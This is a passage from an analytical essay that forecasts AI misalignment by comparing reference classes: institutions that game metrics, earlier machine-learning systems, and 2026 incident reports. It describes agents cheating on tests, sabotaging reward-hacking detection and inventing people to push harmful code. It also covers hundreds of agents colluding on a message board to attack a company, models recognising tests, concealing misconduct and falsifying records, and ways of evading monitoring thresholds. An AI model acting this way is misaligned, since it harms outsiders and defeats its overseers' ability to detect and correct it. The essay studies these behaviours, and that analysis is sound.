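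Missing records can also make targets look better than they are. Bevan and Hood note that nobody systematically checked the figures behind the English ratings, many of which came from the organisations being rated. Evidence of gaming emerged by luck, from particular inquiries and inspections. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look hard for bad news. Soviet officials who were supposed to check on factories sometimes helped them game their targets, because the officials were judged by the same figures. An AI company that advertises its agent's scores has a similar reason not to question them.

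The Chicago and English figures avoid part of this problem because researchers counted the honest classrooms and trusts too. But they are rates within a few systems that had already attracted attention, so we can't infer from them what share of all institutions with metrics suffer serious gaming. No one seems to have a list from which to calculate that share.

### Kokotajlo's comparison with companies

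In *AI Goals Forecast* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, uses organisations to think about what a trained system might come to want. He considers an imagined system called Agent-3, which can do all the work of a human research engineer. Its developers have trained it mostly to complete difficult tasks, and partly to follow a written set of principles. He lists several kinds of goal it might end up with, including the written principles, a distorted version of them, proxies for a high score, and reinforcement itself, meaning the high scores or whatever training does to reward them.

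A simple argument for the last of these is that training adjusts the system away from any other aim that leads it to a lower score than it could have had, so in the long run only the aim of scoring well should survive. Kokotajlo's main objection is that this "doesn't really happen with humans or human organizations", and the nearest human example he can think of is a drug addict.

Later in the same document he partly takes this back. He suggests that the corporate equivalent would be a company obsessed with its share price, or with short-term profit and power, and asks whether that describes most companies. The two remarks are easier to reconcile if we separate wanting a score for its own sake from wanting what it brings. The clerk who opened false accounts at Wells Fargo presumably wanted to keep her job, and would have had no reason to keep opening them once the targets were gone. A system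 that valued the score itself might keep trying to raise it, or try to take control of how it was calculated. While the scoring continues, though, the two motives may lead to similar behavior.

The comparison with organisations doesn't settle the question even among the forecasters. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that reinforcement would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals, while two colleagues gave 5 and 20 per cent. Their estimates for proxies ranged from 50 to 80 per cent. Several kinds of goal can be prominent at once, so these figures need not add up to 100.

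Kokotajlo's description of a company with a humanitarian mission is more useful for predicting behaviour. Such a company often rules out options that plainly conflict with its mission, then chooses whichever remaining option brings the most profit, power or prestige. He calls this an "if-else compromise" because the company follows one goal in obvious cases and another everywhere else. All three forecasters gave at least an 80 per cent chance that Agent-3 would have something like it.

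A company can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it. Staff may reinterpret the mission's wording, or the company may grow tenfold by hiring people for sales, legal work and public relations, who work as they would at any other company. Similarly, an AI trained to be honest might come to treat misleading but literally true statements as honest if that helped it finish more tasks.

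This is a plausible picture of many companies, but Kokotajlo doesn't count how many fit it. The evidence from England and Chicago is fairly consistent with it. Ambulance staff seem to have altered times that were just over the limit, where a small correction was easy to excuse, rather than inventing whole journeys. A shop's refund agent that had reached the same kind of compromise would refuse to steal from a customer but might mark a complaint as resolved when the customer had only stopped replying.

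### Conscience and law

People in institutions had values before anyone gave them a target. Bevan and Hood divide those who work under targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, while "honest triers" don't report them but don't falsify anything. "Reactive gamers" share the organisation's aims but cheat when they have reason and opportunity, and "rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate the data to hide what they are doing. St George's, a London hospital trust, acted as a saint in 2000 when it drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the programme before the government could withdraw its approval.

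The teacher in the earlier example did some untested work because she got 6 units of satisfaction from it. If she got none from either task, she would do b hours of tested work and no untested work, however small the bonus was. A trained system could behave the same way if nothing in its training gave it a reason to do the unmeasured part of its work well. Pretraining on human text may supply something similar to the teacher's satisfaction, but it is uncertain how much would survive heavy training on a score.

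Targets also act on people less directly than training acts on a network. Bevan and Hood think honest staff may start gaming targets as they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, but a teacher can still accept a bad rating and stay honest. A network has no such choice, because if honesty lowers its score, each adjustment to its weights tends to make the network less honest.

The law also restrains people. Chicago disciplined some teachers and principals after the retests, and Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of employees and paid large fines. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, though the law can punish its developer. This gives the developer a reason to prevent obvious harm, but the developer may also prefer not to look for hidden harm.

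Some of these differences make AI systems easier to manage. A developer can record everything an agent does, repeat a test a thousand times and retrain the agent without negotiating with a union. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher also has to divide limited energy between two tasks, but an agent can often do both if the developer finds a way to score both.

The rates don't transfer directly to AI systems, however. If 5 per cent of teachers cheat, 95 per cent of classrooms have an honest teacher, and some of those teachers may report a colleague. Copies of one agent would probably all cheat in the same situation, so they offer less protection against cheating.

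### What would make gaming dangerous

Institutions that are run on metrics usually produce much of what their overseers want, along with some cheating where the rules are vague or a small change in a figure matters a great deal. A forecaster who relied on this class alone would expect an AI agent to do mostly useful work but sometimes game its score, and would not be surprised by reward hacking in machine-learning systems. That prediction is closer to "safe by default" than to "dangerous by default", provided that users can see the gaming and developers can correct it.

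The same record gives reasons to expect worse outcomes under some conditions. Chicago's experience suggests that stronger pressure on a score produces more cheating, particularly from those who can't reach the standard honestly. The harm also depends on what the score leaves out, as the case of the eye patients shows, so a developer should worry more about an agent that handles medicines than about one that handles refunds. Gaming is harder to correct if the agent keeps the records that its overseers rely on. Powerful institutions can also resist reform. Freitas-Groff uses governments and companies as a reference class for how large a share of the world's resources an AI might control, but in every case counted here, overseers could still discipline the institution.

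Bevan and Hood's example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. He seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have killed few enough patients to avoid detection if he had known about the monitoring and its thresholds. People like Shipman are very rare, and his case doesn't suggest that trained systems will often resemble him. But an agent that knew a bank's review schedule could avoid detection in the same way.

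Bevan and Hood recommend random visits, face-to-face scrutiny and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure. Developers can vary their tests of an agent in the same way, and more cheaply, but this won't help if the agent recognises the tests.

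## Earlier machine-learning systems

Researchers have often seen machine-learning systems game the scores they were trained on, as the examples of schools and hospitals suggested they might. These systems share more causes with the target system than any other reference class does, so a base rate from them would need less adjustment than one from foxes or ambulance crews. But most of the available figures come from experiments designed to find faults, and the figures don't all count the same unit.

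### From a list of failures to experiments

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published about 60 examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as literally written without doing what its designers meant. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The list shows that many kinds of learner exploit badly written objectives. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody kept a matching list of training runs in which the objective worked well enough.

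A system can also go wrong when the objective is right. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same score throughout training. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, so developers can correct this kind of fault with little effort if they think of the difference beforehand. However, the researchers created the ambiguity on purpose, so their result can't show how often it arises by accident.

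### How a narrow fault spreads

Both of these faults stayed within the task, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported one that spread beyond it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on 6,000 exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. When they then asked it open questions unrelated to code, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent.

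Training on the same code caused almost no misalignment when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user, which fits the evidence that pretraining text shapes the character a model plays. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. Its other answers were also misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

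*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers tried several training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well without the wider harm. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The damage therefore depends partly on the starting model, so it is risky to apply a misalignment rate measured in one model to another.

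This route to misbehaviour is artificial, because no sensible company would train its assistant on thousands of examples of sabotage. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to commercial practice in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

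Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced its wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although it cheated just as much. As with the security class, what the behaviour meant in context seems to have mattered more than the behaviour itself.

The 12 per cent figure is a conditional rate. It estimates how often one model sabotaged one kind of work after it had learned to cheat, which the researchers had made sure would happen. To apply the figure to a new agent, a forecaster also needs to know how likely developers are to let a model learn to cheat during normal training. Tests of released models provide some evidence about that.

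### When cheating changes the measurement

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, set out to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task forbade. On its standard set-up, METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested.

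The estimate then depended on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95 per cent range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

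None of the rules for scoring shortcuts is obviously right. Counting a shortcut as a failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overrates a model that could only cheat. The checklist of causes includes a model's power relative to its overseers, which was hard to judge here because of the model's tendency to cheat.

METR believes that the cheating rate can also change with the prompts in its set-up and the exact wording of the tasks. The result is still good evidence that a leading developer can release a model that cheats on hard tasks fairly often, so the first step in MacDiarmid's experiment is plausible. METR's measurement doesn't show that the cheating leads to the wider misalignment in such a model.

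### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that went beyond cheating on a test and acted against people or organisations outside it. In July 2026, AISI was running a security challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took such action on the live internet without being asked. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

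Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate would be roughly 4 to 15 per cent. But that figure combines models that behaved very differently. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
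|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

By Salmon's standard, "runs of the AISI challenge" is not a homogeneous class, because the rate differs by model. If the forecaster counts models instead of runs, 2 of 7, or 29 per cent, did something unsanctioned at least once. The other five models had only about nine runs each. If all five had shared Sol's rate of 1 in 35, there would still have been a 28 per cent chance of no incident in their 44 runs, so they may be no safer than Sol.

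The conditions were far from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

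These conditions affect the 8 per cent in different ways. Switching off the filters removes a barrier to harm without giving the model a new disposition, so it is a smaller problem for the prior than it seems. The difficulty of the task is a bigger problem, because an agent that deceives people only when it believes it can't succeed honestly may never do so while issuing refunds. AISI notes, though, that the faulty instructions can't explain everything, because in some runs an agent went outside its task despite having all the information it needed.

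AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the 10 runs are closer to a few independent cases than to ten.

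### Seven hundred agents and one message board

Dependence between agents was much stronger in an incident at OpenAI in the same month. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. This flaw affects an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal system they all used. About 1,200 agents took part in the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

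The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the answer improperly. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had obtained within hours of setting up the board. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

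How common was the misconduct? METR's figures support several answers.

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All that OpenAI launched (at least 20,000, if "tens of thousands" is taken literally) | 3.5% at most |
| The 1,200 or so that used the message board | About 58% |
| The 533 that were already active on the board before the attack | Over 90% |

The lowest figure understates the agents' disposition to take part, because most of them never found the board and so were never invited. The highest figure includes the effect of agents influencing one another. Participation rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. One agent had also been assigning work on the board for days, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that originated with it.

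Statisticians use the effective sample size to express how much such linked cases are worth. If n cases all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about an average as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, 1,200 agents count as 1,200 cases, and with perfect correlation they count as one. Nobody has estimated ρ for this incident. If it were only 0.1, the 1,200 agents would be worth about 10 independent cases, and the margin of error around 58 per cent would grow from 3 percentage points to about 31. Adding more agents wouldn't help much, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this example.

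Some of the correlation came from the messages, and a developer can remove that part by keeping agents properly apart. The rest comes from shared weights. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of Sol. A thousand isolated runs of one model can measure quite precisely how that model behaves in a given situation, but they provide only one case for estimating how often training produces a model like it.

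Even different models may each count as less than one independent case. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses mistakes in research done by AI systems, warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make these systems' outputs more correlated than people's. Companies train on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods, so a fault in one model is some reason to expect it in others. For the same reason, a good record shared by several models is less reassuring than it appears.

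The internal research model was never meant to become a product, and METR did not investigate how its training had produced this conduct. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether its developers took the ordinary care that matters for judging what happens "by default". But the copies of Sol came from a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking requests switched off for the test.

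### Ordinary use and developers' own assessments

People give AI agents an enormous number of tasks that end without incident, and no one writes reports about them. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Even in its unusual test, the great majority of runs went as intended.

A hypothetical example shows how much under-reporting could matter. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million tasks a day and users report 10 serious faults in a year, or 1 in 365 million tasks. If users notice and report only one serious fault in every thousand, the true rate is 1 in 365,000. That is still thousands of times lower than AISI's 8 per cent, so heavy under-reporting is compatible with a very good record per task, even though there would be about 27 serious faults a day. This calculation applies only to faults that leave noticeable signs. Well-hidden faults might never be reported.

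Developers have more evidence than users do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on its testing published with the model on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. This overall rating takes the company's safeguards into account, and a model with many minor faults could still receive it. The rating is based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which separately claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model had some bad dispositions.

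One argument in that report is a reference class forecast. Anthropic reasons that experience with its earlier models makes hidden, severe misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The class is a good one because Anthropic's models resemble one another more closely than they resemble animals or human institutions. But this similarity also means that the models are not independent cases, and a weakness in their shared methods could have gone unnoticed in all of them. Anthropic lists related doubts among the report's limitations, including that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

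Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A developer that revises its prior in response to bad news deserves more trust than one whose rating never changes. The revision also suggests that "very low" had been too confident.

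Newer models may be improving. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit and is much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits that users set. The audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic has also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests. Engineers improved boilers and aircraft in the same way, and these results are evidence that correction works for AI too, at least on the faults that testers have learned to look for.

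### Faults that training can reduce

A more direct test of correction came in August 2026 with Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten faults, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and flattery. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the top method for each fault also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

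Most of this work was on open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and the researchers had chosen models with plenty of room to improve. In a test closer to commercial training, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and only 2,400 examples, this version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten faults, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

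If developers can reduce a known fault this easily, ordinary care should keep many known faults rare. This is good, though limited, evidence for "safe by default". Chen and colleagues point out that their tests are only proxies for conduct in real use, that they didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that an agent has no test to improve on when a fault is unknown. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that when people can't easily judge the work, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

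The automated researchers also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had tested the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance, which many human researchers have probably done. At most 18 involved copying the format of the tests or trying to mislead the reviewer, so a stricter definition of cheating gives a rate of about 1 per cent. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar projects at another organisation, where models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when.

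### Which faults reach the record

Experiments on AI go through the same kind of selection as stories about bad metrics. An experiment in which a model calls for human enslavement attracts attention, while one in which fine-tuning leaves a model as polite as before may never be published. Researchers call this publication bias, and something similar can happen within a single paper. Betley's eight chosen questions gave a rate of 20 per cent, more than three times the rate for the wider set, and readers who remember only one number will usually remember the higher one. The researchers reported both rates, so readers can correct for the choice of questions.

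Selection can inflate reassuring results too. Chen and colleagues warn that they compared human researchers' ideas with the best of roughly 150 automated attempts, which overstates the quality of that attempt because the ranking depends partly on luck.

Companies choose how much to disclose, which affects comparisons between them. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's system cards contain relatively little information compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. Ranking companies by the number of faults in these documents might therefore put the most candid one last. OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR, an outside tester, from publishing conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

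The people who count faults increasingly rely on AI models to find them. METR had over a thousand very long records to read from the Hugging Face incident, so it used copies of Sol, one of the two models involved. The copies made errors that METR was slow to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In at least 96 of the records, agents had also falsified some of their own actions, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's tests. Most of the graders come from the same family of models as the system they grade, so their agreement that a reply is harmless may only reflect a shared assumption.

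### From a hard test to an ordinary day

Testers look for faults by creating the situations most likely to produce them, as a carmaker does when it drives a car into a wall. The resulting rate can be correct for the test and far too high for normal use. A forecaster can adjust for this by estimating the rate separately for each kind of situation s and then weighting by how often each one occurs:

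P(fault) = Σ P(s) × P(fault | s).

Suppose an agent cheats on 20 per cent of impossible tasks and 0.1 per cent of possible ones. In a test where 35 per cent of the tasks are impossible, it cheats about 7 per cent of the time. In a job where only 1 per cent are impossible, the same agent cheats about 0.3 per cent of the time. The separate rates for possible and impossible tasks are more useful than either average, because a shop can estimate how often its refund agent will meet a complaint it cannot honestly resolve and weight the two rates accordingly.

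For routine refunds, this evidence supports the same hopeful conclusion as past software and institutions do, and most of the gaming is likely to occur on complaints that the agent can't close honestly. "Safe by default" is much harder to defend for an agent that works for days on a difficult goal with open internet access, because agents from two leading developers deceived or attacked outsiders in those conditions. One of the Hugging Face investigators called that incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence.

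### Models that recognise a test

The adjustment assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would in the same situation at work. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, g its fault rate when it believes it is in a test, and q its rate when it believes the situation is real. The tester observes

observed rate = r × g + (1 − r) × q.

If a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, a true misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent will look like 1 per cent. A model that thinks a test is a game may instead do things it would never do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. AISI was uncertain what its agents believed, so either error is possible in its results.

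Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its written reasoning. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the company that test recognition was not yet distorting the results much, but he expected later models to recognise tests better and mention it less often. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates the problem, partly because some of a model's reasoning doesn't appear in the text that testers read.

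METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were easy to see, because a developer able to notice and report cheating would probably also notice something worse. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

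Suppose a developer is about to retrain a model that cheats. She gives an 80 per cent chance that retraining will remove the cheating, 10 per cent that it will leave it as it was, and 10 per cent that it will teach the model to hide it. She then runs a set of tests that a reformed model would certainly pass, an unchanged one would pass 5 per cent of the time, and a concealing one 90 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unchanged falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but the chance that it is concealing its cheating stays at 10 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't help her much if the model recognises them all. METR thinks that ruling out concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release. It also credits OpenAI with not training Sol to make its written reasoning look good, because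 a model trained that way might learn to leave its intentions out.

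## Checking each class against how language models turned out

Language models offer a test of the other reference classes. Before 2023, few people had used a capable general-purpose chatbot, so anyone forecasting how one would behave had to reason from animals, children, machines, institutions or simpler programs. Now millions of people use these models every day, and researchers have tested them closely. If a class would have misled a forecaster about these models, it deserves less trust as a guide to how their successors will behave.

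The table compares the classes on four questions. The first row shows how language models had turned out by 2026, and each of the other rows shows what a forecaster relying on that class alone would probably have expected.

| Class | Can it represent the intended goal? | Does it pursue that goal? | Does it game scores? | Do faults yield to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Yes, very well | Usually in ordinary use, less reliably on hard or unusual tasks | Sometimes, mostly when honest success is difficult | Usually, once developers know of them, but some return |
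| Natural selection | No | Only through proxies | Yes, once new options appear | No expectation, as nobody was correcting |
| Animals bred by people | Hardly | Yes, for traits the breeder selects | Through traits nobody measures | Yes, if the breeder can see them |
| People and upbringing | Yes | Mostly, with a dangerous minority | Sometimes, when nobody is watching | Often, over years |
| Software and technologies | No | It has no aims | Not deliberately | Yes, after failures |
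| Institutions run on metrics | Yes | Partly | Yes, more under pressure | Partly, and new gaming follows |
| Machine-learning systems up to 2022 | Mostly no | In conditions like those of training | Yes, if the score has a loophole | Yes, if designers foresee the difference |

Institutions and people are the classes that best match how language models turned out. Natural selection would have misled a forecaster on the first question, which is a serious miss because our ancestors' ignorance of genetic fitness is one of the main explanations for how humans turned out. A forecaster relying on past technologies would have had no warning that a product might cheat on purpose. Earlier machine-learning systems have the most similar training, but they were also a poor guide on the first question, because most had not learned from human writing.

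Institutions also have an unfair advantage in this comparison, because expectations such as "partly" and "more under pressure" fit a wide range of outcomes. A forecaster who relied on this class could hardly have been badly wrong. The expectation that models wouldn't understand the goal, which turned out to be false, was much easier to disprove.

### Predictions that people wrote down in advance

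Anyone who fills in such a table in 2026 already knows how language models turned out, so they can reinterpret a reference class to fit. For example, a supporter of the evolution analogy could point out that people eventually learned about genes and went on using contraception. They could then argue that the analogy should have led us to expect models that understand the goal and ignore it, and count a miss as a success. Predictions made before the results were known are harder to adjust, though few are precise enough to score.

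In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to acquire resources and prevent people from shutting them down. Some models have since sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, but people disagree about whether they did it for the reasons he gave.

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of expected difficulties, in June 2022. He warned that a fault might return after developers had suppressed it, and that many problems would not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. His main example was a system that changes its behaviour to look better aligned and deceive its programmers. He was sure that superintelligent systems would have this problem. Lacking better information, he guessed that roughly half the problems would first appear after this one as systems became more capable.

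Models well short of superintelligence have since tried to conceal their misconduct. This could count as a success for Yudkowsky, because the problem is real, or as good news, because it appeared while people could still study it. His rough guess is that about half of the problems are still to come.

In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope predicted that AI systems would occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, partly because they already seemed to use processes fairly similar to ours. This opposed Yudkowsky's argument that human minds occupy a tiny part of that space, so AI designs could be very different from us and dangerous.

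*The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives another expectation in a footnote, recalled from memory rather than taken from a published record. In 2015, its author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have goals that were easy to observe, as intelligent animals do. Chatbots then learned to hold intelligent conversations with hardly any goals of their own. The expectation looks less mistaken now that developers have turned the same models into agents that pursue a task for days.

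### How far one observation should move a forecaster

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Let A be the claim that trained systems turn out much as people do, and B the claim that they turn out much as natural selection's products did. For an observation E,

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

Suppose that E is "capable language models usually do what their developers want in ordinary use", and that E was 60 per cent likely under A and 20 per cent likely under B. The likelihood ratio is 3. If A and B are the only two possibilities, a forecaster who began with even odds should now favour A by three to one, a probability of 75 per cent. One who began at four to one for B should move to 43 per cent for A.

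One observation can also partly cancel another. If cheating on hard tasks was 50 per cent likely under A and 75 per cent likely under B, learning that models cheat multiplies the odds of A over B by two-thirds, which lowers them from three to one to two to one.

Well-behaved models are far from independent cases, so a tenth adds very little evidence to the first nine. It would be a mistake to multiply the odds by three again for each one, which would move them by a factor of 59,049 after ten models.

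Hindsight distorts the comparison by changing these probabilities. If B's supporters decide after the event that B had made good behaviour 50 per cent likely all along, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the record is only weak evidence against B. They may be right about B, but the probabilities of good and bad behaviour under B have to add up to 100 per cent, so they would also have to accept that bad behaviour would have been only weak evidence for B.

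### Before and after a system could win

Yudkowsky and Soares think the record of language models so far is weak evidence about the systems that worry them. In a passage from their book, quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals from the time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

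They also doubt that friendly behavior reveals much about current models. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the book's online supplement, calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them repeatedly until they said friendly things. A model can play a kind assistant without being kind, just as it can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. Later systems may also work on different principles or rewrite themselves, in which case lessons from current models might not apply.

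In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes gives a more specific reason for treating the good conduct of today's language models as no evidence either way about how artificial superintelligence (ASI) will behave. He thinks these models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless, and that imitation alone can't take a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they would build up new sciences, as humanity did. He believes they couldn't unless they kept or discarded ideas according to results. He expects that this would make them more like the older reinforcement-learning agents, which pursued their objectives by any means available, and that the influence of human text would gradually fade.

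A reader replied that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, and that a system that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them.

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a page from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that gives a further reason for doubt. OpenAI said that its methods relied on people's ability to supervise AI and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. If that is right, the last column of the table is the least safe to extend to stronger systems.

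This disagreement can be put into the likelihood ratio. Let c be the probability that a stronger system's dispositions will have the same causes as those of present models. If they do, suppose the good record was 60 per cent likely if the stronger system will be safe and 20 per cent likely if it will be dangerous. If they don't, the record was equally likely in both cases, say 40 per cent. The ratio in favour of safety is then

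[0.6c + 0.4(1 − c)] / [0.2c + 0.4(1 − c)].

It is 3 when c is 1, about 1.7 when c is one half, and 1.1 when c is one tenth. People who agree on every fact about language models can therefore still draw very different conclusions about their successors.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 essay, sets c very low. It argues that the danger comes from systems that can plot as people do, and that language models are not such systems. Its author expected that developers could make these models 1,000 times larger, with the training methods of the time, without producing agency. One reader thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement, and suggested that models might become powerful while still planning in written language that people can inspect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their planning in writing, and they showed more agency than the essay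 would lead one to expect. Its author could fairly reply that training methods had changed by then.

### Whether the pessimistic view can be wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against. They say that a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about existing systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their view had been compatible with this all along.

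They illustrate the problem with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. Nobody should take the poisoning plot seriously without specific evidence for it, even though one could say that most possible goals for sharing cookies aren't generous.

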